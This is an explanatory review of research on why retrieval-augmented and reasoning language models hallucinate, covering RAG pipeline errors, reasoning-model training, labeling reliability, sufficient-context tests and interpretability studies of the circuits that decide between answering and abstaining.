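# Why retrieval-augmented and reasoning models hallucinate: the mechanisms that studies have found

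## How the two kinds of system work and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Researchers call the text a hallucination when it reads plausibly but neither the facts nor the model's source material support it. Hallucinations persist in two kinds of system that looked likely to make them rarer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, runs a search before the model answers and adds the documents it finds to the model's input. The model can then base its answer on those documents rather than on parametric knowledge, which is what training has stored in its weights. Reasoning models, which became widely known through OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, write out a long series of steps before their final answer, and in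 those steps they can check a claim and withdraw it. Explaining why both still hallucinate requires knowing how each works and what a given study counted as an error.

### One question through a RAG pipeline

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval-augmented pipeline like those companies use and sorted its errors into 16 types.

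Before anyone asks a question, software cuts every document into short passages called chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Here the cut separated the answer from the country's name, which the question contains. One chunk named the Philippines and attributed its natural disasters to its location. The next chunk, which held the answer, explained that "the country" faces the Pacific Ocean, where 60% of the world's typhoons form.

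Splitting text into chunks can also lose an answer before any search takes place. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) cut about 21,000 passages into chunks and discarded the very short leftovers. Of 500 test questions, 23 lost their answer with 80-token chunks, compared with 3 with 140-token chunks.

When the question arrives, the system embeds it too and retrieves the chunks whose vectors are nearest. In the typhoon case, the retriever returned the general chunk and missed the useful one. A reranker, a separate model that scores each retrieved chunk against the question, then passes on only the top few. It cannot recover a chunk the retriever missed, and it may drop a useful one. In an example from Leung and colleagues, the system was asked to compare two prison sentences, but the reranker placed one defendant's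 sentence below the cut-off and the final answer reported it as missing. Irrelevant chunks can also rank too highly. Asked on which exchange a company trades, the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange" because highly ranked but irrelevant chunks mentioned New York, even though the documents did not contain the answer.

The system next puts the surviving chunks, the question and some instructions into a prompt, within a length limit. When Muthyam's system retrieved five chunks, at least one came from the right passage for 83.4% of questions, but the prompt contained the answer for only 79.6%. Packing may not explain the whole gap, because a chunk can come from the right passage without containing the answer. The study also used a small, old generator with a 512-token limit, far below current limits.

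Finally, the language model generates the answer. In the typhoon example, it gave the causes as "geographical location, climate, and topography", which is vague and leaves out the point about the Pacific. The model can also make mistakes when the prompt contains the right text. In another of Leung and colleagues' examples, the model wrote that a patient had a history of Parkinson's disease, which appears nowhere in the hospital records.

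Leung and colleagues ran 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine through the pipeline, and an automatic check marked 832 answers as wrong. Their classifier traced 28.7% of these errors to chunking, 31.5% to retrieval, 7.1% to reranking and 32.7% to generation. These shares are rough at best, because the classifier and the researchers agreed on the stage for only 57.8% of the 377 errors that the researchers also examined by hand. The researchers attributed 161 of those errors to retrieval and 93 to generation, while the classifier attributed 127 to retrieval and 122 to generation.

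### How developers make a reasoning model

Before reasoning models existed, users could get a model to write out intermediate steps by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A reasoning model produces these steps without being asked. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write this as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces a reasoning trace T and an answer A. Reasoning models differ from ordinary chat models in their training, and Wang, Yu and colleagues see no obvious difference in architecture.

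One part of that training is supervised fine-tuning on long traces. Developers collect worked solutions and train the model to predict each next token in them, so it learns to imitate their form as well as their content. The traces may come from a stronger model or from a search procedure. In the o1-journey project, for example, researchers built a tree of possible reasoning steps, scored each step for correctness, and used paths through the tree to create traces that contain mistakes followed by backtracking. Training on such traces is one way a model can learn to write "wait" and start again.

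The other part is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more probable. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For mathematics or code, a simple program can often check the answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running the code. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. A process reward scores the individual steps, usually with a second model.

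GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train R1, shows how little information an outcome reward carries. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt receives an advantage A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose a correct attempt earns a reward of 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and one attempt in four is correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempt receives an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempt, including those in its reasoning trace, whether or not the steps were true.

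Distillation transfers the result to another model, usually a smaller one, by fine-tuning it on the stronger model's traces. DeepSeek released several small models trained this way, with no reinforcement learning of their own. Many academic experiments use them because they take little compute to run.

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describe fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant way to train reasoning models. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced traces with poor formatting and mixed languages, and that fine-tuning first fixed these problems. Researchers still disagree about what each stage contributes. Some studies in the survey find that reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already reach, because the base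 model's success rate catches up when it can try a problem many times. Other studies find that models trained with reinforcement learning produce solutions the base model never did.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, and several explanations of hallucination refer to particular parts of the transformer. Suppose a prompt includes a museum's web page that gives a closing time of 6 pm, and the model has so far written "The museum closes at". It must now choose the next token.

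It represents the current position as a long vector, and each layer adds something to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream:

new state = old state + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads mainly copy earlier tokens, and one of these could copy the "6" from the web page. A feed-forward network (FFN) processes each token separately, and researchers think FFNs store many of the facts a model learned in training. If most museums in the training data close at 5, an FFN may make "5" more likely.

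Suppose these are the only two candidates and both start with a score of zero. A head in a middle layer adds 2 to the score of "6", giving it a probability of 88%. A later FFN adds 3 to the score of "5". The probability of "6" drops to 27%, so the model will most likely give the wrong closing time, even though the right one was in its input and had the higher score for several layers.

The numbers are invented, but researchers can look for such reversals in real models with a method called the logit lens. It takes the state x after some layer and treats it as the final state: LogitLens(x) = LayerNorm(x) × W, where LayerNorm rescales the vector and W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final state into a score for every token. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), for example, compares these readings before and after an FFN to estimate how much parametric knowledge the FFN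 added. The readings are approximate because training fits W to the final layer, not the intermediate ones.

### Faithfulness, factuality and the trace

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied documents and factual if it agrees with the world. An answer can have either property without the other, as the museum example shows.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
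| **Faithful to the page** | The page lists 6 pm, the answer is "6 pm", and the museum does close at 6. | The page lists 6 pm and the answer is "6 pm", but the page is out of date and the museum now closes at 5. |
| **Unfaithful to the page** | The answer adds that Sundays are free. The page has nothing on prices, but the claim is correct. | The answer adds that Sundays are free. The page has nothing on prices, and the museum charges every day. |

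Most of the disagreement concerns the lower left cell. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts such an answer as a hallucination, for a practical reason. If a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority email support, the company wants the answer to come from its current policy, not from what the model learned in training, which may concern another plan or an earlier year. An ordinary user asking about the museum may be glad of the extra fact. In the upper right cell, the user has more reason to object than the designers, because the model has done what they asked but the user is still misinformed.

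*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) divides unfaithful content into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the documents, and extrinsic ones, which have no basis in them. The paper also points out that if the documents are accurate, every factual error is unfaithful. Real document collections, however, often contain errors.

Reasoning models add a third relation, between the trace and the final answer. The trace may contain a false statement that the answer does not repeat, or its conclusion may differ from the answer. The trace may also fail to reflect the computation that produced the answer, which is what Hu, Gu and colleagues mean by an unfaithful chain of thought. This sense of "unfaithful" does not concern documents, so studies of unfaithful reasoning and studies of unfaithful RAG answers may measure different things.

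### Why the reported rates differ

Leung and colleagues call hallucination relatively rare in RAG. By hallucination they mean fabricated content, the main error type in 34 of their 832 wrong answers, or 4%. Their scheme has a separate type for misinterpretation of the retrieved text, with 178 cases. Anyone who defines hallucination as departure from the documents would count those too, and the share rises to about 25%. (Their classifier matched human labels for the error type only 40.3% of the time, so neither figure is precise.)

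Whether an answer counts as a hallucination also depends on how much hallucinated content is allowed. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) flag an answer when its share of hallucinated fragments exceeds a threshold α. An answer with one hallucinated fragment in ten is flagged at α = 0 but not at α = 0.2. Longer answers are more likely to be flagged at α = 0 because they contain more fragments that could be hallucinated.

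The choice of questions also affects the measured hallucination rate. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark, TRIVIA+, from questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, so that they would find more hallucinations per hour of annotation. The benchmark's 35% rate therefore describes a deliberately difficult sample and is not an estimate of how often RAG systems hallucinate in use. Differences of this kind probably explain some of the dispute over whether reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones.

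### How researchers label hallucinations

Much of the RAG research uses the *RAGTruth* dataset (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which contains 17,790 responses from six models to 2,965 prompts for question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses. Two annotators independently marked the exact words in each response that the source text did not support. In one example, the recommended time for the best ultrasound pictures was 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy in the source but 20 to 32 in the response. The annotators classified each marked span as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. Niu and colleagues counted all unsupported additions as hallucinations, but separately tagged those that might be true so that others could leave them out.

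By this standard, 43.1% of the responses contained a hallucination. The rate ranged from 29.1% in question answering to 68.6% in the business descriptions, and from about 14% for the two OpenAI models to 66% for Mistral-7B. All six models date from 2023, so the rates have little bearing on current systems. Researchers still use the dataset heavily because hardly anything has replaced it. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public RAG benchmark its authors know of with human labels fine enough to test detection token by token.

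Human labels of hallucinations are not fully reliable. The RAGTruth annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. When other researchers annotated 408 of the responses again, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then reviewed the whole test portion and counted 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels. They attribute the difference to errors that the first annotators missed, though a stricter reading of "unsupported" may account for some of it. Long documents make labeling harder. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators for TRIVIA+, where a context can run to 94,000 characters, and measured an individual accuracy of about 77%. Accuracy was 89% where two annotators agreed, so the team collected up to six votes per sample.

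Since human annotation is slow, many studies use a detector, which is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples. They usually score it by F1, which combines precision (how many of the flagged answers are really hallucinated) with recall (how many of the hallucinated answers the detector flags). Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and reached an F1 of 78.7% on RAGTruth responses, compared with 63.4% for a prompted GPT-4 Turbo. Such results depend heavily on the test data. The fine-tuned detector of Chen and colleagues scored 0.996 on a benchmark of hallucinations that a model had been asked to write, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on hallucinations that occurred naturally.

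The remaining option is a language-model judge, which receives the documents and the answer and decides whether the documents support the answer. Some datasets combine a judge with human checking. In the HalluRAG dataset, for example, GPT-4o assigned the labels and people verified them, according to *LUMINA* (2025). On TRIVIA+, a judge did as well as any trained detector, but its accuracy was only 74.9%. The choice of judge can also change the result considerably. Yu and colleagues' method has a judge check an answer claim by claim, and when they replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, recall on the 408 re-annotated responses rose from 0.718 to 0.983.

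Using judges to supply the reference labels creates a worse problem. Chen and colleagues scored one judge-based detector against labels from a language model and obtained an F1 of 0.929, but the same detector scored 0.692 against human labels. The two models presumably make similar mistakes, so each appears to confirm the other.

### Evidence for a cause

Explaining why a model hallucinated requires more evidence than identifying the hallucination. Studies on this subject use four kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

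Error counts are the weakest evidence of cause. A researcher or a program reads failed answers and assigns each one a cause. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested how reliable such diagnosis is in agentic RAG, where a model searches several times and each search builds on the last. They planted a known fault at one search step, reran everything after it, and asked several methods to find the faulty step. One rule picked the first step in 96% of all failures, so it found 91% of the faults planted there and none of those at the second or third step. A language-model judge and a repair-based method located only 25% to 48% of the later faults.

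Correlations with internal signals are somewhat better, because they concern the computation that produced the answer. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) traces how information flows from the prompt to the output and finds deeper, more distributed paths behind correct answers than behind wrong ones. But a signal can accompany hallucination without causing it. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) notes that artifacts in RAGTruth may correlate with its hallucination labels. For example, hallucinations are much more common in the business descriptions, so a signal that only distinguishes that task from the others will seem to predict hallucination.

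A causal intervention changes one thing and measures the effect. The change may be to the input, as when Pothuru and colleagues plant faults in it, or to the model, as when a researcher adds noise to selected attention heads. This rules out many coincidences, but it doesn't show whether the same thing happens without the intervention. For example, amplifying an FFN until the model errs proves that the FFN can cause errors, but not that it causes the errors the model makes in normal use.

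The best evidence for claims about training comes from controlled training runs, in which researchers start from the same model, change only the data or the reward, and compare the results. Hu, Gu and colleagues describe such experiments on synthetic tasks, in which reinforcement learning generalized to new problems when the earlier fine-tuning had covered basic skills, but not when it had used whole reasoning traces. Comparing two finished commercial models cannot isolate a cause, since they differ in size, data and much else that their makers do not publish. Because controlled runs are expensive, most use small models, and whether their results hold for the largest ones is usually a guess.

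## When the retrieved text does not contain the answer

In the pipeline that Leung and colleagues examined, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a fault in chunking or retrieval. After such a fault, the model often works from text that lacks the answer. It can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining or by answering correctly from parametric knowledge. To measure how often it does neither, researchers first need a test of whether a set of documents is enough to answer a given question.

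### A definition of sufficient context

Many earlier studies classified passages as relevant or irrelevant, but a relevant passage can describe the right person and still leave out the fact needed to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore assesses the question and context together. The context is sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that context. Otherwise it is insufficient, for instance because it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

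"Plausible" means only that A′ could be an answer to the question, so for a question about a birthplace, A′ must be a place. A′ may be false, so a museum page with an out-of-date closing time is still sufficient context for a question about when the museum closes. Applying the definition doesn't require the correct answer, so a system can use it on live questions, for which nobody has the correct answer yet.

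Some questions require several facts in sequence, and researchers call each step a hop. The context for such a question is sufficient if the model can answer by combining facts in the text, without inventing a connection between them. For example, a passage stating that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient to answer where Bob was born, because he may have been born elsewhere. The context becomes sufficient if it also states that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

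Joren and colleagues use separate rules for ambiguity. If the question is "What sport does Mia play?" and the context mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, they count the context as sufficient because it holds an answer for either Mia. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the context states only that Ali lives in Paris, the context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient. The two examples are similar enough that careful readers could probably disagree about cases like them.

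To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues tested several automatic raters on 115 deliberately difficult examples that they had labeled by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human label on 107 of them (93%), though with so few examples the true rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Checking whether the known correct answer appears in the text matched the human label on 80.9%.

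Joren and colleagues then ran this rater on standard benchmarks. For MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four hops and come with 20 passages each, they used only the subset labeled answerable. The rater still judged the context insufficient for 55.4% of the items. Some of these judgments may be wrong, since long chains are hard to check. Even so, researchers who assume that every MuSiQue item contains its answer will blame the model for many errors that come from gaps in the text.

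### How often models answer anyway

Joren and colleagues found that 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could be right. In other cases, the text supplied some of the facts needed and the model knew the rest. For example, one question asked which role the star of a certain film had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*, and the context named the actresses but not their roles. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from pretraining explains most of the correct answers, although many remained after they removed the questions that the model could answer without any documents. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

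The models also abstained less once they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%, but its 100% rate was probably caused by the prompt rather than by a lack of knowledge. Part of the decline is desirable, because some of the documents contained the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites an earlier, more direct measurement, in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

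Newer models still answer when they should not. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, from September 2026, gave 12 models 300 questions with sufficient documents and 300 with insufficient ones, and told them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient documents. Some of these answers may have been true, but they all broke the instruction. The models also refused to answer up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient documents.

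The same study tested four methods that assess evidence based on the answer a model generated from it. The questions were about invented news, so models could not answer them from parametric knowledge. The methods ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence only 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, where chance is 50%. The answers evidently look much the same whether or not the documents support them.

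The largest of those 12 models has 32 billion parameters. *LIT-RAGBench* (March 2026) included bigger ones and found that many of them filled gaps in the evidence with content that fitted the context but had no basis in it. It also measured how often models abstain when the text is sufficient. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large reasoning model, abstained in 12.0% of these cases, and the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained more often. A low hallucination rate can therefore mean that a model recognizes missing evidence, or only that it abstains often. Neither test covers the strongest models of late 2026.

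Whether an instruction to abstain works seems to depend on what the text contains instead of the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models the same questions under four conditions, with five passages each time: supportive, degraded but still answerable, missing the answer, and misleading. To make the misleading condition, the experimenters replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. The same paper reports a consistent result for questions that the documents only partly cover, where the right response is to answer the covered parts and abstain on the rest.

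The misleading condition is a questionable test of abstention. The altered passage contains a plausible answer, so it counts as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition. A model that repeats the false answer is being faithful to the passage, and to abstain it would have to distrust the passage based on its own knowledge. The success with missing evidence also needs to be reconciled with the 40.0% to 99.3% reported in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*. The passages in that study probably came closer to answering the question, which makes it harder to notice that the answer is missing.

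### Can one true fact make things worse?

Joren and colleagues classify retrieved text as either sufficient or insufficient, but retrieval often finds one of the facts needed for a multi-step answer and misses the others. Lathkar (2026) argues in *Anchored Confabulation* that finding one fact can be worse than finding none, because a confirmed first step commits the model to a line of reasoning. The model then fills in the remaining steps from its parametric knowledge, Lathkar argues, with details that are fluent and specific but wrong.

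Lathkar tested the idea on 160 three-hop questions from MuSiQue, which provides the correct answer to every hop. The prompt contained retrieved passages plus zero, one, two or three of these intermediate answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each version. The outcome measure, parametric hallucination confidence (PHC), takes some unpacking because it is not an error rate:

PHC = AUC(conf(A), G*)

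Here conf(A) is a confidence score based on the answer's wording. It rises with the number of named entities and falls with hedging phrases. G* is 1 if a system that retrieves from a network of extracted facts scored higher on the question than ordinary RAG, and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 suggests that the ordinary answer was poor. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen question with G* = 1 received a more confident answer than a randomly chosen question with G* = 0. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative, and a higher value means that the model sounds more certain on the questions it handles worse.

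With retrieved passages, PHC was 0.613 with no added facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three. Without passages, adding one fact lowered PHC from 0.594 to 0.534. Lathkar concludes that a partial chain and retrieved text together increase confident error, and calls the result causal proof.

The rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is too small to support that conclusion. Lathkar's significance tests compare each value with 0.5, not with each other. With 99 questions where G* = 1 and 61 where G* = 0, a standard approximation gives each value a standard error of about 0.04, roughly the size of the rise. The effect also appears for some models, numbers of hops and ways of scoring confidence but not others. The broader score in the table uses five features of the answer, including its length and how many of the question's entities it mentions.

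| Model and questions | Confidence score | PHC, no facts | PHC, one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, three hops | Wording | 0.613 | 0.656 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, three hops | Broader | 0.616 | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three hops | Wording | 0.570 | 0.526 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three hops | Broader | 0.614 | 0.662 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three hops | Wording | 0.616 | 0.591 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, two hops | Wording | 0.682 | 0.676 |
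| Claude Sonnet 4.6, four hops | Wording | 0.672 | 0.649 |

PHC rises in two of the seven rows. To explain the pattern, Lathkar proposes a law that PHC rises once the model has ⌊n/3⌋ of the n facts. For four-hop questions, the law predicts a weak rise at one fact, but the measured PHC fell.

More seriously, Lathkar fixed G* from the run with no added facts, so once the prompt contains a fact, G* no longer indicates whether the new answer is wrong. If the fact helped the model answer some of the difficult questions correctly and confidently, PHC would rise even though errors had fallen. The return to near 0.5 with three facts is also weak evidence, because the answer to the last hop of a MuSiQue question is the answer to the whole question.

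The baseline result is also uncertain. The main pipeline gave a PHC of 0.702 on the original questions with no added facts, but 0.531 on 200 fresh MuSiQue questions, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.5. Lathkar attributes this to the very short reference answers in the fresh set, which make G* noisy. In a separate test, GPT-4o's repeated answers to the G* = 1 questions agreed slightly more after one fact was added (p = 0.069). Anchoring remains a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment does not establish that adding one true fact increases confident errors.

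### How a model comes to answer or abstain

These experiments treat the model as a sealed box. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at the moment before each wrote its first token. Their starting point is the score z that the model gives to every possible next token. They collected 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and counted every other token as the beginning of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for an input x is

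Δ(x) = z(c*) − z(a*)

where c* is the highest-scoring answering token and a* the highest-scoring abstaining token. The model leans toward answering when Δ is zero or more and toward abstaining when it is negative. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

The questions came from three datasets. KUQ supplied questions that nobody can answer, such as those about unsolved problems and future events. SQuAD 2.0 supplied questions paired with passages that do not answer them, and MuSiQue supplied multi-hop questions with one supporting document removed. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. Its mean AUROC (the same quantity as AUC) was 0.811, so a random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time. But the margin favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, and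 this rate ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

The average combines very different results from the three datasets. Across the ten models, the margin favored answering 39% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and 33% in KUQ, but only 10% in MuSiQue, which is the closest of the three to a failed retrieval. However, the margin also favored abstaining on 42% of MuSiQue's answerable questions, so the 10% figure reflects a general tendency to refuse multi-hop questions rather than an especially good ability to recognize a missing document.

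To find where the margin comes from, Nguyen and colleagues split it into the amounts that each attention head and FFN adds through the residual stream:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

The term κ covers whatever does not come from a head or FFN. Each contribution v is the component's output vector projected onto the direction that separates c* from a*. A positive v pushes toward answering and a negative one toward abstaining. In one example, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis, a question that KUQ classes as an open problem. An FFN in layer 19 contributed +8.27. Later components pushed toward abstaining, including an FFN in the last layer that contributed −2.73, but the final margin was +7.94 and the model began its answer with "Yes".

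A large contribution does not show that a component matters for telling the two kinds of question apart, since it might push equally hard on both. Nguyen and colleagues therefore attached a gate to each of the 72 to 87 most promising components per model. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output. They left the model's weights alone and adjusted the gates in three stages:

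1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, they continued training with an added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed closed anyway received the label "abstention-promoting".
3. Starting again from the result of the first stage, they added a pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed open received the label "commitment-promoting".

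The commit-abstain circuit consists of the components that consistently resisted either pressure over repeated runs. It contains 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's heads and FFNs (median 5.2%). Adding up only the circuit's contributions gives the correct sign of the margin in 88.4% of cases.

The labels "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" do not always describe a component's effect. Training tends to keep a gate open when its component adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that contributes 0 on answerable questions and −1.5 on unanswerable ones would only promote abstention where abstention is right, yet it meets the condition for "commitment-promoting". Nguyen and colleagues give the opposite example of a component that contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones, which counts as "abstention-promoting" although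 it raises the margin on both.

The proposed explanation for hallucination is that commitment-promoting components tend to act earlier than the other group. They outnumber that group by an average of 2.7 to 1 at 60% of the model's depth and 1.8 to 1 at 80%, though in Gemma 3 4B the ratio has fallen to 1.1 to 1 by then. The margin rises until about 80% depth whether the model will wrongly answer or rightly abstain. It then drops sharply in the cases that end in abstention, but in the wrong answers it keeps rising and turns down only near 90%, too late to prevent the answer. On this view, the model hallucinates because the correction arrives late and is too weak, even though its internal state carries information that the question is unanswerable.

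When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components labeled abstention-promoting, the model switched from abstaining to answering on 17.1% of all test questions and the other way on 7.8%, a net shift in the expected direction. Removing the components labeled commitment-promoting also made the model answer more often, when it should have made it abstain more. The model switched to answering on 31.7% of questions and to abstaining on only 3.4%, and the AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.069 when they removed the same number of random components. This would be expected if the commitment-promoting group includes components that lower the margin on unanswerable questions.

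The other intervention multiplied the output of chosen components. Tripling the output of components that promote abstention reduced false answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised false refusals from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Multiplying it by 1,000 did not help further, and about 26% of the unanswerable questions still received answers. The same treatment of components that promote committing to an answer nearly eliminated false refusals. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the abstention signal is intrinsically too weak to guarantee abstention.

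The asymmetry may be an artifact of the method. After multiplication by 1,000, the next layer receives little except the amplified output, so the rest of the model's state is effectively lost. A model disrupted this much will usually appear to answer, because only 17 tokens count as abstaining and every other token counts as answering. The tripling experiment is better evidence because it disturbs the model less. It shows that these components can influence the decision, but not that their weakness causes the false answers in normal use.

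The claim that useful information gets lost in the sum has better support. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the circuit's components, and it decided correctly whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A similar classifier trained on random components reached only about 69%. Most of the gain came from KUQ, where accuracy rose from 70.7% to 92.3%, but the topic of a KUQ question may reveal that nobody can answer it. On SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, where the model has to detect that a document lacks needed information, the gains were 8 and 7 percentage points. The classifier also beat the margin on HotpotQA questions whose supporting passages the researchers had replaced with distractors, which look relevant but do not answer the question.

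The method can misjudge responses, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Ministral 3B was given a passage about a Scottish election, which reported that many of Labour's key figures had not returned to parliament. Asked whose key figures had returned, it responded, "Labour's key figures did not return." This response is faithful to the passage and arguably corrects the question's premise, but Nguyen and colleagues count it as a false answer because the premise is false and the model did not abstain. The circuit's contributions summed to −5.22 in this case while the full margin was about +1.4, so components outside the circuit determined the outcome.

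### Features that mark a familiar name

Older work explains the same decision by what the model recognizes. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. For each feature, they computed a separation score, the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones (or the reverse).

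The best features separated the two groups across all four types of entity. They appeared in the middle layers, around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features to see how the chat model's behavior would change. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The unknown-entity feature also weakened the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. These interventions were causal but strong,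 with an added vector about twice as long as the state it modified. The effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model refuses by default, and known-entity features switch the refusal off. The name "Michael Jordan" activates these features, so the model answers. The model can hallucinate when a name such as "Andrej Karpathy" is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model lacks the requested fact.

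This appears to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' account, in which a push toward answering builds up first and abstention comes late. The two may be compatible, because the contributions v measure only a component's direct effect on the output scores. If an early known-entity feature prevents a later component from producing a refusal, that effect is counted in the later component's contribution. The studies also used different models and kinds of question.

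*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fits the Anthropic account less well. The study searched 32,768 features of a small model for those that accompany refusals and wrong answers. For refusals, a single feature produced the opening token that carried the causal effect. For wrong answers, the strongest features concerned topic, phrasing and format, and none marked a commitment to answer. If familiarity routinely switched off refusal in this model, one might expect a feature for it to stand out among those linked to wrong answers. The search could have missed such a feature because the autoencoder was trained on the base model, not the instruction-tuned version under study.

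It is still unclear what these features do in RAG when a familiar name appears in documents that lack the fact. Retrieval tends to find passages that mention the entity in the question, so it could make the entity seem known without supplying the answer. That would explain why models abstain less when they have documents, but it is still a guess because Ferrando and colleagues tested questions without documents.

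### Does the circuit hold for reasoning models?

Size alone does not seem to be an obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues also located the circuit in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, and a classifier trained on it improved decisions by 6.3 percentage points on datasets it had not seen. Reasoning traces do pose a problem, because the margin compares tokens that could begin the response, and a reasoning model begins with its trace. Its first token is usually neither an answer nor an abstention, so the method would count almost any such token as a commitment to answer. Nguyen and colleagues also capped each response at 256 tokens, which leaves no room for a long trace.

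In one set of experiments, the first token and the full response disagreed in 2.4% of cases, mostly because the model began to answer and then reversed itself. Such reversals are rare in short responses, but reasoning models learn from traces that contain many of them. A long trace gives the abstention signal many more chances to take effect, but also gives the model more chances to reason its way to an answer.

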